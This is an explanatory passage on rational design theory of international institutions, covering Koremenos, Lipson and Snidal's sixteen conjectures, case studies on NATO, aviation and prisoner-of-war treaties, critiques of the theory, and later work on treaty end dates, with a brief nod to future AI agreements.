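# Rational design theory tested on trade, environmental and arms control treaties, and what carries over to AI agreements

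## What the conjectures say and how they can be tested

International agreements take very different forms. The United Nations admits almost every state, while the G7 admits only a few rich ones. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives large economies more votes than small ones, while the UN General Assembly gives each country one vote. Some treaties have no end date, and others lapse after a few years. Most agreements between two countries create no organisation.

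Rational design, a theory from international relations, holds that treaties differ because negotiators had different problems to solve. According to the theory, states deliberately include inspectors, vetoes or an exit clause to overcome particular obstacles to cooperation. Political scientists have tested it on trade, environmental and arms control agreements. The results are also relevant to newer subjects such as advanced AI, where governments that wanted a treaty would have to make the same choices about who joins, who checks compliance and who may leave.

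Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal gave the theory its standard form in 2001 in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*. They made sixteen predictions, each linking a cooperation problem (an obstacle to a beneficial agreement) to a feature of the agreement. They called these predictions conjectures because they had not derived them from a single formal model, though other scholars had derived close variants. The article opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, which also contained eight case studies and a closing article by the same three scholars.

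In rational design theory, an international institution is an explicit arrangement that states or other international actors have negotiated and that requires, forbids or permits certain behaviour. The definition covers both the World Health Organization, which has a headquarters and staff, and diplomatic immunity, which has neither. It excludes tacit bargains. John Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of 'Rational Design'*, objects that it also excludes arrangements that some states impose on others, although these can be just as explicit and calculated. The objection matters for testing because a treaty that one side dictated may reflect only that side's wishes and not a shared problem.

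The conjectures rest on four assumptions. The first is purposeful design, meaning that self-interested states build institutions to advance their joint interests. This allows for gradual change and for choice among existing bodies. For example, the countries that generate most patents moved intellectual property from the UN agency responsible for it to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where enforcement was better. It also allows for mistakes, since negotiators can misread their situation.

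The second assumption is a long "shadow of the future", meaning that states expect to deal with each other often enough, and care enough about later gains, for cooperation to be possible. The third is that agreements have transaction costs, which are the costs of negotiating and administering them. If two countries build a dam together, these don't include the cost of the concrete. The last is that states are risk-averse, so they prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average outcome.

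### Features and problems

The theory sorts the contents of agreements under five headings.

- Membership is the rules on who may join, from restrictive to inclusive. NATO, the Western military alliance, accepts a new member only after the country has met certain political conditions and brought its armed forces up to an agreed level.
- Scope is the range of issues an agreement covers, including any payments or penalties that negotiators link to it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons.
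- Centralization means giving a task such as monitoring, bargaining or settling disputes to a single body. An agreement can centralize one task and leave another to its members: WTO panels judge trade disputes, but the injured country has to do its own retaliating.
- Control is how members take collective decisions, above all the voting rules and vetoes. The UN Charter gives the permanent members of the Security Council a veto. Control and centralization can move separately, because a new office for collecting statistics changes nobody's vote.
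- Flexibility covers provisions that let parties adjust, suspend, renegotiate or leave their obligations. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, had an escape clause, which lets a country suspend an obligation for a time, for instance during a surge in steel imports, without leaving the agreement. International commodity agreements go further: their first terms typically run for five to seven years, and then the members must negotiate again.

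The other part of each conjecture is a problem. A distribution problem is a disagreement over which of several possible agreements to choose, because each favours different parties. For example, Canada and the United States know roughly how many Pacific salmon there are but disagree over how to divide the catch. The problem disappears when both sides prefer the same agreement and is most severe when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

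An enforcement problem is the strength of each party's incentive to cheat on an agreement that benefits all. It is very small for agreements on technical standards, since a country that departs from the standard mostly hurts itself. It is larger for the ozone treaties, because every country gains if all of them stop making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but each would save money by continuing to make them while the others stop.

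Number means how many actors matter to the issue and how unequal they are. Sulphur from factories in the American Midwest falls as acid rain on eastern Canada and New England, so it concerns two governments. Greenhouse gases from the same factories concern far more. Number is part of the situation negotiators find, while membership is something they decide. Over time, though, earlier decisions about membership can affect number. Once the European Union had fixed its membership, monetary union became a question for its fifteen members at the time, regardless of the effects on outsiders.

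Koremenos and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty because they expect each to call for different provisions. Uncertainty about behaviour is not knowing whether others are complying, as with a ban on biological weapons research. Uncertainty about the state of the world is not knowing what consequences actions or the agreement will have. For example, claimants to the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea would have to divide an unknown amount of oil. Uncertainty about preferences is not knowing what other parties want. A trade dispute over American beef from hormone-treated cattle involved all three, because it was unclear whether the hormones harmed anyone, whether Europe was protecting its consumers or its farmers, and whether sellers would label the beef honestly if the two sides settled on labels.

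Later work has lengthened the list of cooperation problems. *The Continent of International Law*, a research project that codes a random sample of treaties, distinguishes twelve.

### How strong is the incentive to cheat?

Enforcement can be measured more exactly than the other problems. Koremenos and colleagues propose measuring it by the minimum discount factor that cooperation requires. A discount factor, written δ, is the present value of one unit of benefit in the next round of dealings, so a state with a δ of 0.5 values a gain in the next round half as much as the same gain now.

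The usual way to calculate the minimum is with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two parties choose, round after round, whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each receives R. If both cheat, each receives P. A party that cheats while the other cooperates receives T, the temptation, and leaves its victim with S. The payoffs rank T > R > P > S. Suppose each side cooperates until the other cheats and never cooperates again afterwards. Steady cooperation is then worth R in every round, or R/(1−δ) in total. Cheating brings T once and P for ever after, or T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperation pays when

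R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The numerator is what a state gains by cheating in the first round. The denominator is that gain plus what the state loses in each later round. S does not appear in the fraction because, under both plans, the state never cooperates while the other state cheats.

Suppose R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If the temptation T is 4, the minimum discount factor is (4−3)/(4−1), or 0.33. If T is 5, the minimum rises to (5−3)/(5−1), or 0.50. A government with a discount factor of 0.4 would keep the first agreement and break the second, even though full cooperation is worth the same to it in both.

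The minimum depends on the issue's payoffs and how often the parties meet, not on how patient a government actually is. If the rounds in the second example come once a year, a state has to value next year's benefits at 50 percent or more of this year's. If they come every seven years, the same threshold of 0.50 per round is about 91 percent per year. In principle, then, a researcher can rank issues by the severity of their enforcement problem without knowing anything about the governments involved. In practice, researchers can't get T or P from a treaty and have to judge from the history whether the incentive to cheat was large or small.

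### The sixteen conjectures

Each conjecture describes what happens to one feature when one problem grows and everything else stays the same.

| | When this grows | States choose | Because |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Enforcement problem | More restrictive membership | Large groups find cheating harder to deter, and a club can keep its benefits from outsiders |
| M2 | Uncertainty about preferences | More restrictive membership | A costly entry test puts off states that do not share the goal |
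| M3 | Distribution problem | More inclusive membership | Relative gains matter less among many parties, and more trade-offs open up |
| S1 | Number, with more varied interests | Wider scope | Parties that rank issues differently can exchange concessions |
| S2 | Distribution problem | Wider scope | Those who gain on one issue can compensate the losers on another |
| S3 | Enforcement problem | Wider scope | A cheat on one issue risks retaliation on another |
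| C1 | Uncertainty about behaviour | More centralization | A central body can establish who has complied |
| C2 | Uncertainty about the state of the world | More centralization | States can share the cost of research and pool what they know |
| C3 | Number | More centralization | One forum costs less than many separate negotiations |
| C4 | Enforcement problem | More centralization | A third party can judge disputes, expose cheats or withhold resources |
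| V1 | Number | Less control for each member | Individual vetoes would paralyse a large group |
| V2 | Inequality among contributors (number) | More unequal control | States whose contribution is vital demand more say, and the rest grant it to keep them in |
| V3 | Uncertainty about the state of the world | More control for each member | A veto protects a cautious state from outcomes it did not foresee |
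| F1 | Uncertainty about the state of the world | More flexibility | Parties can adjust when a shock makes the terms too costly |
| F2 | Distribution problem | More flexibility | States bargain less hard over terms they can reopen |
| F3 | Number | Less flexibility | Renegotiation costs more with more parties |

Three of these deserve a fuller account, because they deal with cheating, with checking and with an unpredictable future.

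M1, on cheating and restricted membership, starts from the economist Mancur Olson's work on groups. When a benefit goes to everyone, each member is tempted to leave the contributing to others, and more so as the group grows. One remedy is to break a large bargain into bilateral ones. A milder one is to form a club whose benefits go only to members, which gives a state a reason to contribute in order to join and to keep contributing afterwards. A small group also avoids a problem that the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke described. If two reliable states let in an unreliable third, they must suspend cooperation with each other whenever they punish it, so the punishment hurts them too.

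All of this depends on whether members can keep the benefits to themselves. An alliance can refuse to defend non-members, but a thicker ozone layer benefits every country, whether or not it has joined the treaty. Restricting membership in that case only leaves more countries free to pollute. M1 therefore holds at most for issues where members can exclude others from the benefits, a condition that its one-line statement omits.

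C1 concerns uncertainty about behaviour. Without a world government, cooperation rests on reciprocity, in which each state keeps its promise as long as the other does, so each needs to know what the other is doing. In the numerical example above, the victim noticed the cheating after one round. If it takes two, the cheat collects T twice, and the minimum discount factor rises to the square root of its old value, from 0.33 to 0.58 with the smaller temptation and from 0.50 to 0.71 with the larger. Slow detection can therefore make an agreement fail even though nobody's payoffs have changed. False alarms also do damage, because a state that punishes an imaginary violation may provoke real ones.

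A central body can help with both without any power to punish. Koremenos and colleagues borrow the example of the law merchant, under which traders could ask a central figure about a stranger's past dealings before doing business. The same figure judged disputes and awarded damages. States can likewise use a central body to learn whether a breach was deliberate or excusable. Under WTO rules, a country needs authorisation before it retaliates, so its partners are unlikely to mistake the retaliation for a fresh breach. Under C1, the body supplies information and the members act on it, whereas C4 concerns cheating that would tempt states even if everyone could see it.

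According to F1, an escape clause is worth more when an agreement's possible outcomes vary more. Fixed terms may prove ruinous for a state when conditions change, but a state that refuses to bind itself loses the gains from cooperation. Suppose a country gains 6 from an agreement in a good year and loses 4 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The average is a gain of 1, but a risk-averse government may well decline. If an escape clause lets the country suspend the agreement in a bad year for a penalty of 1, the average gain rises to 2.5 and the worst loss falls to 1. The clause would make no difference if the country lost only 1 in bad years anyway.

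Flexibility has drawbacks, so states do not build it into every agreement. A state's partner has the same escape clause and will use it at inconvenient moments. States also stretch such clauses beyond their intended meaning, and a party to a renegotiation can hold out for a larger share. Koremenos and colleagues expect states not to commit to rigid institutions at all when uncertainty is high and the expected benefit is low. This makes F1 harder to test, because some of the most uncertain cases may have produced no treaty to examine.

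### What a test needs

A test of any of these conjectures has to establish the problem separately from the treaty's provisions. To test C1, a researcher would first work out from the history of the talks how well each side could observe the other, and then record the treaty's monitoring provisions or, preferably, have someone else record them. A researcher who does both at once can easily treat the treaty's inspection provisions as evidence that states could not observe each other, which would make C1 appear true whatever the facts. In *Rational Design*, the closing article of the special issue, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) warn against a similar mistake, inferring what states wanted from the very agreement that those wants are supposed to explain.

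Testing the conjectures requires categories narrow enough to exclude some cases. Duffield finds centralization far too broad. It covers both a secretariat that collates reports and a court that issues rulings. It does not distinguish tasks performed by the whole membership from those performed by a small council or an independent body, or the authority to do a task from the means to do it. Almost every organisation centralizes something, so a researcher who counts any centralized task as support for C1 to C4 will seldom find a case that contradicts them.

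A test must also be able to show that a prediction is wrong. It should therefore include treaties with mild problems as well as severe ones, and treaties that lack the predicted feature. Someone who studies only agreements with both hidden behaviour and a monitoring agency cannot learn whether the first leads to the second. The 2001 case studies mostly supported the theory, but they were open to this objection because each contributor examined only the conjectures most relevant to the case. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge the risk and say they knew of no instance where it had misled them. They have a stronger answer to the related charge that the conjectures were chosen to fit the results. They wrote the conjectures before the case studies began, and of the two they later dropped, one had weak support and the other had strong support.

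Even a careful sample of treaties leaves out failed negotiations, which creates a distortion called a selection effect. If severe enforcement problems often prevent agreement, existing treaties will come disproportionately from cases where those problems were milder or where something unrecorded made agreement easier.

The remaining requirement is a comparison with other explanations, which the 2001 project deliberately did not make. Koremenos and colleagues argued that evidence can count for or against a conjecture without a rival theory to compare it with, and that critics would have accused them of rigging the comparison if they had set up the rival theories themselves. Alexander Wendt's reply in the same issue, *Driving with the Rearview Mirror*, called for attention to rival explanations and to deeper ones further back in the causal chain. Duffield accepted the rationalist approach and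 judged the project on its own terms, but still found it odd that the list of causes had so little on power.

Evidence for V2 cannot be used to distinguish rational design theory from a plain theory of power, because both predict that large contributors will hold more votes. Under rational design theory, the other states give them those votes to secure their contributions, while under a theory of power, strong states simply take what they want. The two theories are easier to separate with F1, since nothing in a plain theory of power implies that escape clauses should become more common as the future becomes harder to predict.

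Koremenos and colleagues reply that leaving out power would distort their results only if power were correlated with the problems on their list, and they see little reason to think it is. But they mention in their own footnotes that powerful states can keep a subject off the agenda, as happened with agriculture in the GATT. This narrows the agreement's scope and also removes a dispute over who gains. A researcher would then find a mild distribution problem together with narrow scope, as S2 predicts, even though power had produced both.

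### Several remedies for one problem

The conjectures are also hard to test because design features can substitute for one another. The predicted responses to an enforcement problem are restrictive membership, wider scope and centralization. For a distribution problem they are inclusive membership, wider scope and flexibility, and for uncertainty about the state of the world they are centralization, vetoes and flexibility. States need not adopt every feature predicted for a problem. For example, a government in trouble might rely on an escape clause or apply to a central body for relief, so a treaty that has one has less need of the other.

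A missing feature therefore need not refute a conjecture. Suppose ninety treaties face severe enforcement problems, and thirty address them by restricting membership, thirty by widening scope and thirty by centralizing. All ninety fit the theory, but a researcher who tests only M1, the conjecture about restricted membership, will count sixty failures. Koremenos and colleagues say that such substitution may have weakened their results.

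The 2001 framework does not explain when states prefer one remedy to another, so a defender can always explain a missing provision by suggesting that some other provision addressed the problem. Testing the remedies for a problem together avoids this difficulty. A treaty with a severe enforcement problem and none of the three predicted responses counts against the theory. So does a large sample in which the three responses, taken together, are no more common where the incentive to cheat is strong than where it is weak.

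Features can also reinforce each other, as when a central monitor identifies which members a club should expel. The conjectures can conflict when an issue has both severe enforcement and severe distribution problems, because M1 calls for restrictive membership and M3 for inclusive membership. Negotiators cannot have both, but they might keep the club small and widen the agreement's scope to settle the dispute over shares. A test that looks at one problem and one feature at a time would count this sensible compromise as a failure of M3.

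### Choosing a design and making it work

If tests showed that states choose inspectors when they cannot observe each other, that would confirm a prediction about what negotiators do, but it would not show that inspectors reduce cheating. Testing that requires evidence from after the treaty enters into force. Political scientists have often confused the two questions. In *The Limits of Design*, Paul Pierson (2000) complained of a marked tendency in the field to explain institutions by their effects, as if the good an institution does could account for its existence.

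The 2001 project kept to the first question. After some argument at the preparatory conferences, Koremenos and colleagues set effectiveness aside, though they suggested that their success in explaining designs indirectly supported the assumption that the designs work. That support is weak, because successful predictions show only that negotiators believed in a remedy or copied it from others who did, and generations of negotiators can share a mistaken belief. Koremenos and colleagues themselves raise the possibility of design "traps", in which states keep an inferior arrangement although a better one is available.

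The second question requires different evidence, namely a comparison of outcomes between agreements that faced similar problems but had different provisions. The better the theory does on the first question, the harder this comparison becomes. If states reserve inspections for the agreements they most expect others to break, treaties with inspections may show more violations than treaties without them, even where the inspections prevent a great deal of cheating. And if every treaty with a severe problem has inspectors, there are no similar treaties without inspectors to compare them with.

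## The first eight case studies, published in 2001

Eight studies in the special issue compared the conjectures with actual institutions. Three covered trade and payments, and the others covered air travel, arbitration between companies, environmental treaties, the enlargement of NATO and the treatment of prisoners of war.

Koremenos and colleagues collected the 37 findings in a table with a row for each conjecture and a column for each study. They marked 25 as support for a conjecture, three as weak or qualified support, five as qualified failures and four as outright failures. From these counts, they concluded that the results strongly supported the theory.

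The success rate differed a good deal between cooperation problems. The counts below include qualified findings on both sides.

| Problem | Findings | For | Against | Findings in favour, by conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, all three kinds | 15 | 13 | 2 | M2: 2 of 2; C1: 2 of 3; C2: 2 of 3; V3: 2 of 2; F1: 5 of 5 |
| Distribution problem | 9 | 7 | 2 | M3: 3 of 3; S2: 1 of 2; F2: 3 of 4 |
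| Enforcement problem | 8 | 4 | 4 | M1: 0 of 3; S3: 1 of 1; C4: 3 of 4 |
| Number | 5 | 4 | 1 | S1: no tests; C3: 2 of 2; V1: 0 of 1; V2: 1 of 1; F3: 1 of 1 |

In their text, Koremenos and colleagues mention fourteen tests of uncertainty, but their table has fifteen, and Duffield also counts fifteen.

Predictions about uncertainty succeeded most often, while those about enforcement succeeded only half the time. This is partly because Koremenos and colleagues define "enforcement problem" narrowly, as an incentive to cheat that would exist even if every state could see what the others were doing. Many scholars also use the term for the fear that another state is cheating in secret, which this framework classes as uncertainty about behaviour. Under the broader definition, some of the successes counted under uncertainty would count under enforcement instead.

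The eight studies tested some conjectures rarely or not at all. None examined S1, which links a larger number of parties to wider scope. Only four findings concerned control, and Koremenos and colleagues say they do not claim too much for them. One came from Thomas Oatley's study of the European Payments Union, a system for settling accounts between European countries after the Second World War. The United States supplied the hard currency and wanted the union to have a say in European economic policy, so it secured majority voting on the managing board. The European governments limited the board's authority and kept a veto over its decisions in a separate organisation. This counted as qualified support for V2, the conjecture that large contributors get more say.

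The case studies produced three findings on scope. In the text of the closing article, Koremenos and colleagues describe these findings as strong support for S2 and S3, but in the abstract they call the evidence on scope inconclusive. The abstract's assessment is more reliable because there are so few findings.

### NATO's entry criteria

Andrew Kydd's study of NATO concerned M2, which predicts stricter membership rules when states are unsure what others want. After the Cold War, NATO's members could not be certain which applicants were committed to cooperation. Demanding entry criteria can reveal this, because if the required reforms are burdensome enough, only committed countries will carry them out. Suppose membership is worth 10 to a committed country and 4 to an uncommitted one. If the burden of the reforms is 6 on the same scale, only the committed country will carry them out. If it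 is 2, both will, and NATO will be unable to distinguish them.

Kydd's model also includes a country outside the alliance, such as Russia, which does not know whether NATO is hostile. A hostile alliance would want to expand as far as it could, so turning applicants away is some evidence of limited aims. In the model, stricter membership criteria make enlargement less provocative, and if they are strict enough, enlargement can reassure the outsider.

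Koremenos and colleagues counted this as support for M2. Duffield objects that Kydd assumed different levels of uncertainty in a mathematical model and did not carefully examine evidence of them. Koremenos and colleagues defend the volume's models by saying that they start from patterns observed in many real cases. But they concede that such models cannot disconfirm a conjecture, and a result that could not have gone against the theory should not raise its success rate.

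The only other mainly mathematical study was Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner's on escape clauses. The two studies addressed one or two conjectures each, so leaving them out would barely change the overall percentage, but it would leave M2 with only one finding.

### Vetoes in international aviation

After the Second World War, American airlines were more efficient than British ones, so the United States wanted open competition on international routes and Britain wanted tighter regulation. *Institutions for Flying* (Richards 2001) examines the arrangements that followed. Pairs of governments signed agreements on which routes airlines could fly and how many passengers they could carry. They let the airlines set fares through the International Air Transport Association (IATA).

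Fares on the major routes required unanimous agreement, and IATA used them to set fares on smaller routes. Its inspectors checked what airlines charged and fined those that broke the rules. This was in effect a cartel, and it lasted more than thirty years. The United States undermined it by deregulating its airlines at home.

V3 predicts that states will want more control over an agreement's decisions when they cannot foresee its consequences. The unanimity rule fits this prediction but contradicts V1, which predicts that states will give up their vetoes as more states take part. Koremenos and colleagues attribute V1's failure to aviation's importance for national security and prestige. A simpler explanation is that the conjectures conflict. When an issue has many parties and an uncertain future, V1 predicts fewer vetoes and V3 predicts more, so almost any voting rule will fit one and contradict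 the other.

The vetoes also affected the findings on centralization. Conjecture C2 predicts that states facing an uncertain future will set up a central body to pool what they know. Richards argued that in aviation they relied on vetoes instead, substituting one design feature for another. Koremenos and colleagues scored this inconsistently. Their table lists a qualified failure of C2, but elsewhere in the article they describe Richards as silent on it.

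It is also debatable whether aviation lacked a central body. IATA set fares, inspected airlines and imposed fines. A researcher who gave those tasks more weight than the bilateral agreements on routes could have scored the case as a success for centralization. Duffield finds a similar difficulty with M3. Early in the article, Richards writes that disputes over who would gain led to inclusive membership, yet closed bilateral agreements defined and largely regulated the markets.

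*Toward a Positive Theory of International Institutions* (Richards 1999) had already offered another account of postwar aviation regulation, emphasising how domestic politics shaped governments' incentives to create international institutions and what those institutions did. Both accounts may be right, but contributors to the 2001 project were not asked to compare the theory with alternatives, so we cannot tell from the aviation case how much the conjectures add.

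### Prisoners of war

In *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties*, Morrow (2001) tested nine conjectures. Six fitted the case (M2, M3, C1, C3, F1 and F3) and three did not (M1, C4 and F2).

The Geneva Conventions set one standard for treating prisoners in every war between their members. States ratify them in peacetime, before they know whom they will fight. Once a war begins, neutral states known as protecting powers, often helped or replaced by the Red Cross, list the prisoners, carry their mail and inspect the camps. The warring parties enforce the standard themselves, mainly by threatening retaliation. In 1942, Germany learned that Canadian soldiers had tied the hands of German prisoners during a raid on Dieppe. It tied the hands of Commonwealth prisoners in response, and Britain then did the same to Germans it held.

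The inspections fit C1, since a government cannot see inside enemy camps. When Japan refused the Red Cross access early in the Pacific war, the Allies took months and sometimes years to learn how it was treating their soldiers. But Morrow thinks the neutrality of the monitors matters more than whether a single body does the monitoring. He supports C1 largely because states negotiate and ratify the standard centrally. This is quite different from the original conjecture, in which a central body establishes who has complied.

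C4 fails because soldiers do much of the cheating, sometimes against their government's policy. A prisoner is most likely to be killed between trying to surrender and reaching a holding area behind the lines. Few soldiers admit to such killings, and reports seldom identify who was responsible. If each army punished enemy soldiers for suspected killings, its mistakes would provoke retaliation, and the violence could spread. A soldier's own army is better able to find out what happened and punish the right person.

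The treaties therefore leave most of the punishment to the offender's own side. Members may prosecute enemy soldiers, but they rarely do so during a war, partly because they fear for their own captured men. Morrow doubts that a strong international agency could collect better evidence from a battlefield than the armies themselves. It might also make the armies feel less responsible for policing their own soldiers. Although the incentive to cheat is strong, a central enforcer would probably make matters worse.

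Morrow notes that an army disciplining its own soldiers follows the logic of C4 at a lower level. But C4 describes relations between states, where enforcement remains decentralized.

C4's score of three out of four is also weak evidence about whether governments with a strong incentive to cheat will create an international enforcer. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the two studies that gave C4 unqualified support involved states delegating power to an international organisation. In Walter Mattli's, private companies chose arbitration centres to settle their disputes, and in Oatley's, the United States played the central role itself.

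F2 predicts flexible terms when states disagree about which agreement to choose. States disagreed sharply about how to treat prisoners but still adopted a rigid standard. Belligerents had tried looser, vaguer rules in the First World War and had to negotiate the details during the fighting. Captors gave prisoners less and worse food than in the Second World War and often made them work for the war effort. Morrow argues that a rigid standard also makes ratification informative, because a state that does not intend to comply may stay out. Koremenos and colleagues scored F2 as a failure but pointed out that they had not considered one form of flexibility, the reservations that states can file when they ratify.

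Prisoner death rates in the Second World War are consistent with the idea that ratification separates states that mean to comply from those that do not. The Soviet Union and Japan had not ratified the prisoner of war convention then in force.

| Prisoners | Captor | Died in captivity |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | Germany | About 60% |
| American and Commonwealth | Japan | 27% |
| German | Soviet Union | 15–33% |
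| American and Commonwealth | Germany | 4% |
| German | United States and Commonwealth | Under 1% |

Nazi racism is an obvious alternative explanation for why Germany treated the two groups of prisoners differently. Morrow responds that Germany's treatment of Polish prisoners changed even though its ideology did not. Germany treated soldiers it captured from the Polish army in 1939 badly. After an explicit warning from Britain, it treated Poles captured later, in units serving alongside the Western Allies, as well as it treated British and French prisoners. By then, Germany had reason to fear retaliation against its own men.

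The Polish case is better evidence for retaliation than for ratification, and the Iran–Iraq War is a clear exception to the pattern, since both sides broke treaties they had joined. In a later statistical study of the laws of war across the twentieth century, reported in *Order within Anarchy*, Morrow found more compliance and stronger reciprocity when both sides had ratified. Compliance also varied with how much room an issue left for violations by individuals, which fits the explanation for C4's failure.

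Neither of the two findings in favour of M2 quite supports it. The conjecture predicts restrictive membership, but the prisoner of war treaties are open to any state that ratifies them, and Duffield notes that the only states outside are those that chose to stay out. The other finding comes from a model that could not have disconfirmed M2.

### The failure of M1

M1, the prediction that states restrict membership when the incentive to cheat is strong, failed in all three studies that examined it. Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach found that excluding a polluter defeats the purpose of an environmental agreement, because the victims need the polluter to join. Morrow found that the prisoner of war treaties had no free riders to keep out, so their membership rules were there for another reason.

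The result surprised Koremenos and colleagues. They concluded that membership rules work mainly by providing information and reassurance, as in Kydd's account of NATO, and observed that institutions rarely expel anyone. The rarity of expulsion is weak evidence against M1, because the conjecture also covers whom a group admits and because states seldom need to carry out an effective threat of expulsion.

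The subjects of the studies matter more, because M1 applies only where members can keep benefits from outsiders. Keeping a state out of the Geneva Conventions does not stop it from capturing soldiers. Morrow contrasts the prisoner of war treaties with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members may not trade restricted chemicals with non-members. This trade ban gives states a reason to join despite much stricter inspections than earlier treaties required. The 2001 results are good evidence against M1 as a general rule, but they are much weaker evidence about issues where members control something outsiders want.

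### Gaps in the table and changes to the theory

With sixteen conjectures and eight studies, the table has room for 128 findings, but 91 of its cells are empty because contributors kept to the conjectures most relevant to their cases. Koremenos and colleagues asked them to look for negative results too, but accept that the table can show only that a problem sometimes influences design, not that it reliably produces a given feature.

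The totals also depend heavily on two studies, one by Richards and one by Morrow, which produced at least seven of the nine unfavourable findings. Without them, the table would have looked close to unanimous. The 37 findings are not independent of one another either, since nine of them describe the same set of treaties on prisoners of war.

Another complaint is that the theory's defenders can adjust it to fit whatever they find. Morrow's result for M3 is an example of this risk. Under M3, a large membership helps to settle disputes over gains because it gives states more to trade. In the prisoner of war treaties, it helped instead because each state that joined was accepting the common standard. Koremenos and colleagues still recorded this as qualified support for M3. They sensibly recommend treating revised conjectures as exploratory until they fit several cases, but by that rule the finding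 should not have counted in favour of the original conjecture.

### Wendt on unknown odds and norms

Alexander Wendt objected that the theory assumes the probability of each outcome is known. The earlier escape clause example also did this by assuming that good and bad years were equally likely. Sometimes negotiators cannot even list the possible outcomes, and they would then struggle to specify which events justify suspending an obligation or what the penalty for suspending it should be.

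Koremenos and colleagues accept the criticism and say they started with the kind of uncertainty that existing theory could handle. They add that states do not build extensive institutions without understanding the problem. In the climate negotiations, for example, governments spent the first years reaching a shared understanding of it. Koremenos and colleagues also expect central bodies, control rules and flexible terms to help with deeper ignorance, because these features let an institution adapt. This is plausible, but they say only that it is likely and cite no test.

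Wendt also argued that states sometimes follow norms about what is right, and will therefore prefer rigid rules in areas such as human rights. For example, no human rights treaty has an exemption for mass murder. Koremenos and colleagues replied that in a random sample of 149 international agreements, 24 percent of human rights agreements had escape clauses, compared with 5.4 percent of economic ones. These figures count against Wendt's broad claim about rigidity, but they do not show that uncertainty explains the difference, because they do not measure how uncertain the negotiators were.

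Wendt took the title *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* from a further objection, that explaining institutions is about the past, whereas designing them means making choices about the future, including choices about values. He doubted that a theory of past choices would help much with this. Koremenos and colleagues answered that nobody can test a theory on choices states have not yet made, and that many new problems resemble old ones closely enough for lessons to transfer. Their defence depends on that resemblance, which someone has to establish separately for each new problem. They agreed that the theory cannot supply the goals.

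### Duffield on the choice of cases

In 2003, Duffield judged three of the studies at best tangential to the project's aim of explaining how states design negotiated agreements. Robert Pahre examined "clustering", in which a state negotiates with several others at once, and acknowledged that it did not meet the project's definition of an institution. Mattli explained how companies choose between existing arbitration bodies, but not how those bodies were designed. The treaties in Morrow's study were partly a record of older customs, so negotiators may have had little left to design. After also setting aside the mainly mathematical studies, Duffield counted two or three that could offer a systematic test.

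Even those had measurement problems. The conjectures describe what happens as a problem grows, but most contributors recorded only whether the problem existed. Almost every negotiation involves some uncertainty, so recording its presence does little to distinguish one case from another. Contributors also measured the same feature in different ways. Kydd measured membership by the strictness of NATO's entry criteria, while Pahre measured it by the number of states that had joined.

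Koremenos and colleagues had said they aimed to develop a framework and begin testing it, and they presented the variety of cases as a step towards covering all international issues. This is a fair defence of a first attempt, but it does not justify how confidently they reported the results. Duffield counted eleven conjectures for which they claimed strong support or better, but the contributors had examined five of those in only one or two studies. Among the seven conjectures with three or more findings, only F1, on flexibility and an uncertain future, received unqualified support every time.

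Duffield recommended that future researchers select cases by explicit rules and agree in advance on how to measure each variable. He also suggested starting with the six conjectures that accounted for 22 of the 37 findings. These conjectures link membership, centralization and flexibility to distribution problems, enforcement problems and uncertainty about the state of the world.

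## Time limits and exit clauses

F1 had the best record of the sixteen conjectures in 2001, but its five successes came from case studies that the contributors had chosen. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) avoided that problem by using a random sample of 145 treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security. It dealt mainly with one kind of flexibility, finite duration, which means that a treaty has an end date after which it lapses or must be renewed.

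An end date gives a country that benefits from a shock a reason to renegotiate. Suppose two countries together gain 10 a year from an agreement and split it equally at first. After five years, a shock moves the split to 9 and 1, with each country equally likely to be the loser. Under a permanent treaty, the country that now receives 9 has no reason to reopen the terms. If the treaty expires, that country needs its partner's consent to receive anything, so the two may well return to 5 each, less the cost of the talks.

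A country that cared only about averages would reject the end date, since it expects 5 a year under a permanent treaty and a little less after paying for talks. A risk-averse country may accept it. One common way to represent risk aversion is to value each outcome at the square root of the gain. An even chance of 9 or 1 is then worth (3 + 1)/2, or 2, which is also the value of a certain gain of 4. Both countries would pay up to 1 a year in renegotiation costs to avoid the gamble. If the shock could move the split only to 6 and 4, they would pay no more than 0.05. In general, when a shock shifts s units from one country to the other, the end date is worthwhile if renegotiating costs each of them less than

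(5 − √(25 − s²))/2.

Koremenos derived the same three relationships from a fuller model. States should choose finite duration more often when uncertainty about the state of the world is greater and when they are more risk-averse, and less often when renegotiation is more burdensome. All three predictions held in the sample. But uncertainty did not predict escape clauses or withdrawal clauses, so the study supports F1 for time limits but not for flexibility in general.

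One possible reason is that these provisions serve different purposes. Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, distinguishes tools that one state can use alone, such as withdrawal, from collective ones, such as limited duration. An end date reopens the bargain for everyone on a date they know in advance. A withdrawal clause would also give the loser in the example some leverage, but a country that was doing well could threaten to withdraw to demand even more. Helfer also cites an older argument by the lawyer Richard Bilder that a treaty with a strict time limit needs other safeguards less. If so, testing each clause separately will miss some of the flexibility that states have arranged.

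Koremenos counted uncertainty as high if shocks could substantially change how the gains were distributed, or if nobody could be confident how the agreement would work in practice. Renegotiation costs and risk aversion do not appear in a treaty's text, so she inferred them from the participants. This method is rough because the same government may be willing to gamble on coffee prices but not on its defence.

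### Earlier treaties between the same states

In *Design in Context* (2014), Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam reanalysed the data, corrected coding errors and pointed out that Koremenos had coded uncertainty by issue area, so every treaty on the same subject received the same score. This makes it hard to separate uncertainty from anything else that varies by subject. Suppose 80 percent of economic treaties have end dates, compared with 30 percent of security treaties. The gap might arise because economic conditions are harder to predict, or because many economic treaties are loans or sales, which end once they have been paid.

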